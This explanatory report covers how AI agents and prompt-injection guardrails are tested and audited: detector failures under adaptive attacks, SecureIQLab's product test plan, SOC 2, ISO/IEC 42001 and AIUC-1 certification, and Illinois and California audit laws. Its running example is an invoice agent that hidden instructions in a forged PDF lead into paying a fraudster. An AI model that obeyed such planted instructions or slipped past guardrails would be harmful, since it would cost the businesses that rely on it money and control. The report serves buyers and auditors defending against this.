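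A guardrail's settings may also stop working when the attacks change. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) set the alarm threshold of three prompt-injection detectors on a clean benchmark, then tested them under five kinds of changed conditions. The detectors let through most of the attacks that succeeded against live models and missed some attacks with high confidence.

A detector's confident mistakes are dangerous if the vendor sends a clerk only the invoices the detector is unsure about. The clerk would never see an attack that the detector confidently labelled harmless. An average over all traffic can hide this problem, since nearly all live inputs are harmless. The auditor should ask how confident the detector was on attacks alone.

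Performance drops further when attackers adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had low attack success rates on fixed tests. The two results are not directly comparable because the fixed test used 420 cases, while the adaptive test used a subset of 40 vulnerable cases. The comparison also used only one small model.

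*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two 2025 studies of adaptive attacks. In one, the attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight published defences. In the other, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve. The paper also warns that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

Fixed benchmarks are still useful for comparing detectors on known attacks, provided the buyer knows what the benchmarks leave out. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), for instance, covers only attackers who get no feedback from the detector and never adjust their attempts.

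### An independent test of runtime products

Buyers of runtime security products have had to rely largely on the sellers' own figures. In March 2026, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) posted a plan for an independent comparison by SecureIQLab, a security testing laboratory in Texas. The plan, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), names 18 products under consideration, including Google's Model Armor, Cloudflare's Firewall for AI and Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS. SecureIQLab says that nobody commissioned the test and that its funding was independent. Vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing.

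The plan has 24 attack scenarios and eight false-alarm scenarios. Of the attack scenarios, eight concern what users send to an AI system, 13 concern what the system sends out, and three concern the documents it retrieves. One of those three hides instructions inside a document, as the fraudster did with the invoice. Several false-alarm scenarios are also relevant to the invoice agent. They check whether a product mistakes an invoice number for a password, treats any 16-digit number as a payment card number, or blocks honest text in another language.

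SecureIQLab gives a product 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without logging it, 25% for logging it without blocking it, and 0% for doing neither. Silent blocking loses points because a security team cannot investigate an attack that was not logged, according to SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026).

Combining blocking and logging into one score can hide a large difference between products. If all scenarios carry equal weight, a product that blocks every attack but logs none would score 75%. So would a product that blocks and logs three-quarters of the attacks and misses the rest completely. The invoice buyer would lose money only with the second product, so needs separate figures for blocking and logging.

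The lab tests products with the settings their vendors recommend. This makes the comparison fairer, but a buyer who loosens a filter after too many false alarms is no longer using the settings that the lab tested. The plan excludes standalone firewalls for AI agents. It includes a scenario on unsafe use of plug-ins but does not assess the full infrastructure that controls an agent. A high score would therefore be stronger evidence that a product screens the text passing through the invoice agent than that it limits the agent's power to make payments.

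Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results, and the lab allows limited retests when it confirms a configuration error. A vendor can also ask to withdraw, but only on one of three grounds, such as that the product is not yet on general sale. If the lab has already tested a withdrawn product, it lists the product as "Tested, not published".

SecureIQLab planned to publish the results on 20 July 2026. AMTSO's public listing for the test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gives the same date. Web and news searches on 4 December 2026 did not find them. The plan allowed the dates to move, for example to give vendors time to fix vulnerabilities, so a delay would not by itself mean the lab had abandoned the test.

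The lab has also released results from a different test, of 12 web application firewalls. Nine scored 100% on prompt injection and the lowest scored 35%, according to SecureIQLab. These scores did not count towards the overall security scores, so a buyer who reads only the overall score learns nothing about prompt injection. The false-alarm test included only 35 harmless AI prompts, so a product that allowed all of them could still have a false alarm rate of about 8%.

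Test laboratories also have to choose between fresh attacks and comparable scores. Ahmed Garhy of SecureIQLab (2026) warned that fixed test scripts become outdated before a lab can publish its results, and said SecureIQLab's platform generates and adapts attacks. But if the attacks adapt to each product, two products no longer face the same test. NSS Labs, another testing laboratory, has announced a framework for AI security products and does not show vendors all the test cases in advance. Withholding some cases makes it harder for vendors to prepare for known attacks, but it does not make the attacks adaptive.

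### Yearly, periodic, triggered and continuous checks

Product tests leave open how often an auditor should examine a particular client's system. The four main approaches detect different problems.

| Approach | What starts a check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | A date | Up to a year of changes |
| Periodic retest | A date, such as the end of each quarter | Changes and new attacks between tests |
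| Change-triggered retest | A new model, prompt, tool, permission or data source | Changes nobody reports, and new attacks on an unchanged system |
| Continuous monitoring | Events in live use | Attacks and errors that the monitor does not recognise |

A yearly audit suits controls that leave records over a long period, such as the clerk's approvals. It is a poor test of the agent's resistance to forged invoices, because the vendor may change the model a month later. AIUC-1 requires quarterly retests, which shorten the longest gap between tests to about three months.

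Cisco proposes a form of change-triggered testing in a separate report on frontier models. It suggests publishing attack success rates for each family of attacks with each model release, and holding back deployment if results get worse for the most important attack procedures and types of content. The invoice vendor could apply the same rule when it changes its prompts, tools or guardrails.

However, a short retest is unlikely to detect a moderate decline in resistance to attacks. If the attack success rate doubles from 1.5% to 3%, testers need about 1,500 attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 200 attacks on each version, they would usually miss it.

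Triggered tests also depend on someone noticing the change. The vendor can run the same set of test invoices every night in an isolated copy of the system and investigate when the answers change. This may reveal an unannounced model update, but it will not reveal new kinds of attack, so the vendor still needs people to try new ones from time to time.

Continuous monitoring produces the most data, but the data can be falsely reassuring. A count of 40 blocked attacks in March, for example, doesn't show how many others the guardrail missed. If the system pays suppliers, the vendor can look for missed attacks by comparing completed payments with bank details that the suppliers have confirmed by telephone. An auditor with written permission can send harmless test attacks through the system and check whether the monitor raises an alert.

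For an agent that handles payments, it is probably sensible for the vendor to monitor payments continuously and retest the agent after every significant change, for outside testers to try new attacks every few months, and for auditors to check once a year that all of this took place. A tool that only summarises meetings may need much less checking.

### Whether the monitoring firm can also give assurance

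A vendor might hire a firm to monitor its agent and also ask that firm to report to buyers on whether the monitoring works. The firm would have good access to the evidence, but it would be judging its own work, which is known as a self-review threat. Suppose it set an alert to trigger when five bank accounts were changed in an hour, and a fraudster changed four without triggering it. To report honestly, the firm would have to say that it chose a poor threshold. The threat is arguably greater than when an auditor only helps to design a control, because the monitoring firm also operates the control every day.

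Frequent testing by an auditor does not have to create this conflict. An auditor could receive a copy of the payment records each night and check every payment for a clerk's approval, while the vendor keeps its own alerts and decides how to respond to them. If the vendor would lose its only alarm when the auditor left, it has been relying on the auditor as part of its own controls.

The monitoring firm can still report facts, such as how many alerts it sent and how quickly the vendor responded. To find out independently whether the monitoring works, the vendor should hire a second firm and give it the original logs as well as the monitoring firm's dashboard. The second firm can then look for payments that should have raised an alert but did not.

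## What assurance reports and certificates establish

An outside firm that tests the invoice agent or checks how it is monitored has to present its evidence in a document that a buyer can use. The buyer may receive both an accountant's report and a certificate, each covering only part of what the buyer wants to know.

### From criteria to a conclusion

Suppose the vendor claims that between 1 March and 31 August its payment software sent no money to a supplier without a clerk's approval. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor can accept the job of checking this claim only if it is independent, has people with the right skills, expects to obtain the evidence and has suitable criteria. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The American attestation standards similarly call for criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete.

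"The agent handles payments safely" is not a suitable criterion, because two competent auditors could read the same records and disagree. The claim about approvals is much easier to judge, but the auditor still has to decide, for example, whether a clerk who approves 50 payments with one click has approved each of them. Criteria can also be incomplete. If they require an approval but don't require the clerk to see the bank account, the vendor could meet them while its clerks approve payments to a fraudster.

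The auditor then sets materiality, which is how serious an error must be to affect a reader's decision. One unapproved payment of €12 may matter despite the trivial amount, because it is evidence that someone can bypass the control.

The auditor can gather evidence by questioning staff, watching a clerk at work, inspecting records or repeating the control. Staff answers are the weakest of these, since people tend to describe a procedure as it should work. Suppose the bank statements list 6,200 payments, and the auditor looks for an approval for each one and finds none for two of them. One is a €1 test payment, and the other is a €9,400 payment that an engineer released by hand during an outage.

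The claim is therefore false as written. The vendor can correct it and disclose the two payments. If it refuses, the auditor can give a qualified conclusion, which accepts the claim except for a stated problem. If unapproved payments turned up throughout the six months, the conclusion would be adverse, meaning that the claim is wrong as a whole. If the vendor withheld the bank statements, the auditor might decline to give a conclusion. The auditor would issue an assurance report in each of these cases, so a buyer has to read the conclusion and can't rely on the report's existence.

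The American procedure is much the same. In an assertion-based examination, the vendor makes a written claim and the accountant examines whether the subject meets the criteria. SOC 2 examinations are of this type, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*. Section AT-C 105 of the AICPA's standards applies to every attestation engagement, and other sections add rules for each level of service. The AICPA proposed revisions to these standards in 2026, which could change how accountants do SOC 2 work. An accountant who finds a material problem must give an opinion on the subject itself, not on the vendor's claim. Otherwise, the vendor could admit the problem in its claim and receive an opinion that the claim is fair.

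An accountant can also help when nobody has agreed on what counts as a pass. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* promotes agreed-upon procedures for AI, on the grounds that SOC reports focus on IT controls and were not designed to validate a system's accuracy. For example, the accountant could run 1,000 specified invoices through the agent and report that it misread four amounts, and the buyer would decide whether four is acceptable. This can be more useful than a formal opinion based on a vague criterion, but the buyer has to understand the test well enough to judge the result.

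### Why one test is not enough for a language model

Auditors of company accounts often test an automated control only once. ISA 330, the international standard on how they respond to the risk of errors, explains that a program should keep working consistently unless someone changes it or the data it uses.

An auditor can test a rule that requires a second approval for any payment over €5,000 by trying a few payments around the limit. If the rule works, the auditor then finds out who can change the software and whether anyone did so during the six months under audit. If the change records are sound, these few attempts support a conclusion about thousands of payments. If engineers can edit the live code without leaving a record, the auditor knows only that the rule worked on the day of the test.

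A language model may treat the same invoice differently on two runs. If the agent misses duplicate invoices 5% of the time, it has a 95% chance of passing a single test and about a 60% chance of passing all of ten independent tests. The vendor can make repeated runs of one invoice more consistent by setting the model to choose its most likely answer each time, but the agent may still make an error on the next invoice. It might catch a duplicate with the same invoice number and miss one with an extra space in the number, whereas the €5,000 rule treats a payment of €7,000 exactly as it treats one of €8,000.

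The change records may also be incomplete, because the vendor's log won't list updates that the frontier developer made to the underlying model. In October 2026, the AICPA issued a practice aid for financial statement auditors that covers how AI differs from standard automation and how that difference may affect their risk assessments, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026).

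Alternatively, an auditor can treat the agent more like a clerk and check a sample of its work. If 59 randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the zero-failure formula used in tests before release gives 95% confidence that the agent errs less than 5% of the time. This limit might suit a tool that sorts emails, but it is very loose for payments, since 5% of 6,200 payments is 310. A sample of past invoices is also poor evidence of how the agent handles forged ones if fraudsters sent hardly any during the period.

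The usual reasoning about automated controls still applies to fixed rules outside the model, whichever model drafted the payment.

### What SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 examine

The vendor of the invoice agent could hold all three of the documents in this table and still have gaps between them.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A service provider's system and the controls around it | An organisation's AI management system | A specific AI agent or product |
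| Examiner | An independent CPA firm | A certification body | AIUC runs the tests; an accredited auditor reviews the other evidence |
| Time covered | One date (Type 1) or a period of months (Type 2) | A two-stage audit, then yearly surveillance audits | A yearly audit, with technical tests at least every three months |
| Result | An accountant's report with an opinion | A certificate valid for three years | An audit report and a certificate valid for 12 months |
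| Evidence about behaviour | Only where a control or criterion calls for it | No required error rate or attack success rate | Results of adversarial and reliability tests |

A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory. A vendor can therefore advertise a SOC 2 report that leaves out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. That category is the closest to whether the invoice agent reads amounts correctly.

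In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also judges whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and lists the tests and their results. The opinion can be clean even if some individual tests failed. For example, the accountant may have found that the vendor removed two former employees' access to the payment system late. An invoice buyer would want to know this, so it should read the test results as well as the opinion.

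SOC 2 reports also divide responsibility among several companies. The vendor can exclude a supplier's controls from the examination, which accountants call the carve-out method. If it excludes the frontier developer's controls, the accountant won't have tested how that developer manages model updates. The report may also list controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate. If the clerk's approval is one of them, a buyer that removes the clerk also removes a control that the vendor's system depends on.

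A SOC 2 report is detailed, and vendors usually share it under a nondisclosure agreement. GBQ's *SOC Reporting Services* describes SOC 3 as the public version, which summarises a Type 2 examination and omits sensitive technical details. A SOC 3 report is therefore a poor substitute for a SOC 2 report when a reader needs to find out whether the accountant examined the agent.

SOC 2 reports also vary in quality. Members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group warned in the Journal of Accountancy that a template approach can produce boilerplate reports. One of them, Jeff Cook, said a report is worthless if the client's business partner rejects it. A poor report can also leave the client unaware of its own weaknesses, according to the article.

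The SOC 2 criteria may soon deal with AI more directly. In a webcast announcement, KPMG said it expected changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI. The AICPA has since published a draft of new criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG also said that AI can matter to a SOC examination in several ways, including when a company uses it to operate a control. For example, if a vendor used a language model to review access logs every night, the accountant would have to find out how often the model misses a suspicious login.

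Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 begins by identifying whether the vendor produces, provides or uses AI, since the standard applies differently to each role. The auditor reviews the management system's documents and design in the first stage, then evaluates in the second whether the organisation manages its AI risks effectively in practice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes both stages and the yearly surveillance audits that follow.

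For the invoice agent, the auditor might check that the vendor assessed the risk of forged invoices, chose someone to deal with it and reviewed the results. The vendor could do all this and then formally accept that 3% of forged invoices will get through. The certificate would still be accurate, because it covers how the vendor manages the risk. A buyer who would accept only a lower rate would need to see the risk assessment itself.

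Accreditation gives buyers some protection against careless certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. The British certifier BSI holds accreditation for this work from bodies in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The US advisory and accounting firm Aprio gained accreditation in July 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

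Auditors can also take controls from the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing and AI. The first version, from July 2025, listed 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and the alliance published auditing guidelines for the matrix in June 2026. An auditor has to match each control with evidence. If a control limits what the invoice agent's account may do, the auditor should ask for the written access policy, an export of the account's current permissions and the approvals for recent changes. If the policy forbids the agent to release payments but the export includes that permission, the auditor has found a failure that could not be detected from the policy alone.

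### How AIUC-1 certification works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six domains. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes what each domain covers, as does *AIUC-1 Certification* from Fin, which sells a certified customer-service agent. The last column of the table applies the domains to the invoice agent.

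| Domain | What it covers | A question about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Use and retention of customer data, leaks between customers, use of data in training | Can one buyer see another buyer's invoices? |
| Security | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, access controls, unauthorised actions | Can text in a PDF make the agent change a bank account? |
| Safety | Harmful or out-of-scope outputs, testing before release, human review | Could the agent send a supplier a threatening email? |
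| Reliability | Hallucinations and unsafe tool calls | Does the agent cite purchase orders that don't exist? |
| Accountability | Ownership, approvals, incident plans, checks on suppliers | Who must act after a wrong payment? |
| Society | Use of the agent for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm | Will the agent write malware for a user who asks? |

The vendor and the assessors first decide which agent to examine. They then collect policies, technical documents and evidence of safeguards, and the vendor fixes any gaps. AIUC tests the agent for problems such as hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. The accredited auditor then evaluates all the evidence and writes a report for AIUC, which alone can issue the official certificate.

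The process is fairly quick. Fin quotes two estimates from AIUC, four to eight weeks and five to ten weeks. A vendor that already tests its agent and keeps good records will have fewer gaps to fix.

The auditor and AIUC collect different evidence. An auditor such as Sensiba (2026) that reviews the invoice agent's code and logs might find that the live agent uses a different prompt from the documented one. AIUC's tests might show that the agent obeys hidden text. BSI describes its part more narrowly, as an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Because "an accredited auditor" may do different work at different firms, a buyer should check who examined the technical controls.

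Schellman and Sensiba also describe the early steps differently. In Schellman's account, AIUC's staff do the first gap assessment and help the vendor fix any gaps. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, Sensiba's own team collects and reviews the evidence, and any gaps are fixed before technical testing. If AIUC recommends a safeguard and later tests whether it works, AIUC faces a self-review threat, even if the outside auditor gave no advice.

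Schellman became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer and full accreditation in November, after AIUC observed its audit of Cresta's customer-service platform. This "witness audit", as Sensiba calls it, let AIUC see how the firm handled evidence from a real client, although one successful audit is a small sample of a firm's work. When Sensiba announced its provisional accreditation, it also listed Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind among the AIUC-1 auditor group.

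A certificate lasts 12 months, but it stays valid only if AIUC tests the agent at least every three months. The Cloud Security Alliance describes these tests as quarterly red teaming, alongside a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter. Two certified agents may therefore have met different versions of the standard, so a buyer comparing them needs to know which version each agent met and its latest test results.

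### What KPMG's certificate supports

KPMG announced in August 2026 that its aIQ Capture platform had undergone more than 900 technical tests. The platform's agent interviews KPMG's staff by voice and turns their expertise into insights for client work, according to CFO Dive. The test scenarios included hallucinations, conversations about high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal who oversees the firm's responsible use of AI in the United States, said the tests had identified no critical or major vulnerabilities.

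This is useful evidence that the version AIUC tested resisted a range of known problems. It gives a client worried that aIQ Capture might invent an expert's opinion more reason for confidence than a policy document would. The certificate is also evidence that somebody outside KPMG examined the agent's controls, although KPMG's announcement does not name the accredited auditor.

The two published facts are not enough to calculate how often attacks succeed. If 900 independent attacks had all failed, the zero-failure formula would put the upper limit on the success rate of similar attacks at about 0.33%. But the 900 tests covered several subjects. If 150 of them were prompt injections and all 150 failed, the limit for prompt injection would be about 2%. Tahirkheli also reported no serious vulnerabilities, which is a weaker claim than no successful attacks. The testers may have seen several attacks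 succeed and rated the problem as minor.

It also matters when the testers counted the vulnerabilities, because AIUC-1 lets a company repair problems before it receives the certificate. Tahirkheli's statement suggests that no serious problem appeared at any stage, but a client should ask for the first round of results as well as the last. An agent that passed in the first round may be more robust than one whose developers blocked only the attacks that had worked.

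KPMG's result is weak evidence about agents with more power. A colleague may receive bad advice if aIQ Capture misinterprets an interview, whereas the invoice agent may prepare a payment to a fraudster if it misinterprets a PDF. Even if both agents passed a prompt-injection test, the results would not mean the same thing, because the attacker would be trying to cause different actions through different tools.

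Tahirkheli called the certificate "evidence of rigor" and said that confidence would still require monitoring, testing and human accountability. Fin likewise writes that certification does not guarantee that an agent will always be secure, safe or reliable. Fieldguide went further, announcing that its certificate "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in demanding audit work. A certificate could support the narrower claim that a named version of the agents met the standard's requirements when AIUC and the auditor examined it.

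The number of tests is also a poor way to compare certificates. Schellman and Sensiba advertise thousands of adversarial scenarios or prompts, while KPMG reports more than 900 tests. KPMG may have counted a group of prompts as one test, or AIUC may have needed fewer tests for an agent with a limited job. A buyer can't tell which from the totals. For the invoice agent, 200 varied attacks on its ability to prepare payments would be more relevant than 2,000 attempts to make it use offensive language.

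### The joint certification with the AICPA

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced an assurance certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to theprofessions.cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

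SOC 2 and AIUC-1 each cover something the other leaves out. A SOC 2 examination of the invoice vendor could establish that only authorised engineers can change the payment software, while AIUC-1 tests could measure whether the agent follows instructions hidden in an invoice. A buyer who receives two separate documents today has to check that they cover the same product. The SOC 2 report might cover a cloud service from January to June, while AIUC tested a new version of the agent in October. A combined engagement could give both parts the same scope if the assessors insist on it.

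The signatures matter because the two parts of the joint certification have followed different rules. A CPA firm signs a SOC 2 report and takes professional responsibility for its opinion. AIUC issues the AIUC-1 certificate, based on its own tests and a report from an auditor it has accredited. If this arrangement continues, the buyer will receive an accountant's opinion on the controls and AIUC's certificate for the agent. The accountant's signature would not automatically cover AIUC's test results, so the buyer should check whether the accountant explicitly accepts or excludes responsibility for them.

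An accountant who wants to rely on AIUC's tests would also have to evaluate AIUC's competence and objectivity, because attestation standards require accountants to do this for any specialist whose work they use as evidence. They would consider how well AIUC can test agents and whether its sale of insurance affects its objectivity. The accountant might repeat some of the attacks or inspect the original logs before accepting the results. For the invoice agent, the accountant could rerun the 20 planted invoices that came closest to producing a false payment.

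Even with a combined certification, some questions would require other documents. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI across the whole organisation, including agents that the vendor did not submit to AIUC. Fin warns that AIUC-1 is no substitute for legal compliance. The AICPA is separately drafting new SOC 2 criteria, so those used for the SOC 2 part may change after the first joint certificates appear.

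### Zeltser's criticisms and AIUC's reply

The most detailed independent criticism of AIUC-1 is *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser. Zeltser writes that the standard does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify, and which tools, data flows and setting to include. The invoice vendor could submit the agent that reads invoices and leave out a second agent that edits the supplier register. A fraudster could then attack the uncertified agent. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

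The vendor also chooses its auditor. Zeltser compares this with SOC 2, where audit firms compete for repeat business and some promise a fast and easy result. An AIUC-1 auditor who accepts thin evidence might win clients from a stricter one. But the vendor can't choose a more lenient team for the technical tests, because AIUC runs them whichever auditor the vendor hires. The risk of lenient auditing is greatest for controls that depend mostly on documents, and Zeltser notes that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains.

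His more serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that this combination creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more companies seek certificates, so it has a reason to make the standard easier to pass or to overlook a failure.

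Zeltser's closest comparison is with credit ratings. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would bear losses on certified agents. The podcast summary in Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1* argues that insurance through Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, gives the tester "skin in the game".

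The reply is right that AIUC differs from the rating agencies, which didn't have to compensate investors whenever a highly rated bond failed. If AIUC certifies an invoice agent that sends €2 million to fraudsters and then has to pay the claim, it has a good reason to test the next agent more carefully. Claims would also show AIUC failures that testers had missed, which it could add to the standard.

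The strength of this incentive depends on the insurance contracts. If other insurers at Lloyd's carry most of the losses, AIUC may keep its fees and lose relatively little when an agent fails. It has no insurance loss on a certified agent whose vendor bought no policy. The policy limit also matters, since a €500,000 limit covers at most a quarter of a buyer's €2 million loss. An insurer can also protect itself without refusing the certificate, by charging more or by excluding payments to fraudsters from the policy. With that exclusion, the invoice buyer would be relying on a certificate for a risk that AIUC had declined to insure.

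Some failures could affect many policies at once. In its *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC agrees that AI creates risks from dependence on the same suppliers and from correlated behaviour. If 40 certified agents use the same underlying model and an update makes them all vulnerable, AIUC could face 40 claims in the same week. This risk is a reason to test for shared weaknesses, but a young company might be unable to pay so many claims at once.

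AIUC could make its reply easier to check by publishing how much of each loss it bears, how many applicants fail, and how often certified agents cause claims. A low number of claims on its own would be hard to interpret in the first few years, because customers may not notice a leak or may settle with the vendor without involving an insurer. Zeltser still recommends treating an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. He also tells buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

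## Laws and agreements that call for outside AI auditors

The vendor of the invoice agent buys a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate because its customers ask for one. In 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, though only of the largest. California now regulates AI auditors but does not require any company to hire one. Six technology companies have also promised the White House that they will use outside auditors, but the agreement is not legally binding.

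| Law or agreement | Who it covers | Must anyone have an outside audit? | How often | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes, from 1 January 2028 | Every year | A summary and a redacted report |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | No, but these auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | Whenever a client orders one | The auditor's registration details |
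| California SB 813 | Auditors who want an official designation | No | Whenever a client orders one | The state's criteria for designation |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed it | No, the commitment is voluntary | Unspecified | Unspecified |

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but neither required a yearly outside audit, as SB 315 does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification, because the earlier laws rely mostly on what developers report about themselves.

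The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit duty to companies that meet two conditions. The company must have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The invoice vendor rents its model and doesn't train one of that size, so the duty would not apply to it, whatever its revenue.

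From 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using models internally. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

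The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act that contains these duties. That section also requires a safety summary with every new model and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A different section requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A clause about equivalent federal laws implies that the audits cover incident reporting too, so developers and auditors may disagree about whether to include it.

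The developer writes the framework, so it has a lot of control over what the auditor tests. One company might restrict a model once it can break into a small firm's network, while another might wait until it can break into a bank. Both could pass an audit if they follow their own rules. The Act requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates recognised standards and best practices, but it doesn't set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back.

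The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't expressly forbid an auditor from judging a safety process it helped design, but the report must disclose conflicts of interest.

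The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention staff interviews or direct testing of a model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary to check the developer's claims, but the developer would have some room to refuse.

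The report must state any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail and explain the audit's methods. A lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them. Under the audit provisions, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive only a redacted copy, so they may find it hard to tell whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

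A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company that barely meets the revenue condition, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The published report may put more pressure on a developer than the penalty does, because customers and insurers can read it.

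The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer must retain an auditor every year, but the 30 days start only when the report arrives, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028. Developers could comply with federal rules instead if a federal law, regulation or guidance document required equivalent audits and Illinois formally recognised it.

### California's rules for auditors

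California approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first creates a public registry (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

Much of the work in the AI assurance market falls outside that definition. Penetration testers hired by the invoice vendor to reassure a customer won't need to register unless the controls they test are there to meet a legal duty. A firm would need to register if a frontier developer hired it to check the safety framework that California law already requires.

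Registration is closer to a business listing than to a licence. Auditors provide their certifications, the standards they apply, their standard operating procedure and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The state publishes this information with a statement that it does not endorse the auditor. A client could use the registry to compare methods, though auditors may redact trade secrets.

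The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any control it designed, implemented or operated for the client. It may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the client while they work on the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final version lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

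According to CalMatters, licensed accountants meet the rules on independence and report contents by complying with California's accountancy law and the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards. If the agency that runs the registry finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. Other auditors face removal from the registry and possible referral to the attorney general.

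The auditor gives the report to the client, but AB 1405 does not require the client to publish it. The report must list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, along with any material gaps in evidence or access. For example, an auditor that never saw the invoice agent's live permissions would have to disclose this. Auditors must keep their supporting evidence for at least ten years.

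The second law, SB 813, allows the state to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or ending it. The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. A designated organisation reports each year on its own methods and funding.

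In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. McNerney's office called SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. Illinois had enacted a law requiring audits two months earlier, so the description is accurate only if it refers to the official designation of auditors. SB 813 expressly lets AI companies operate without hiring a designated organisation or being audited.

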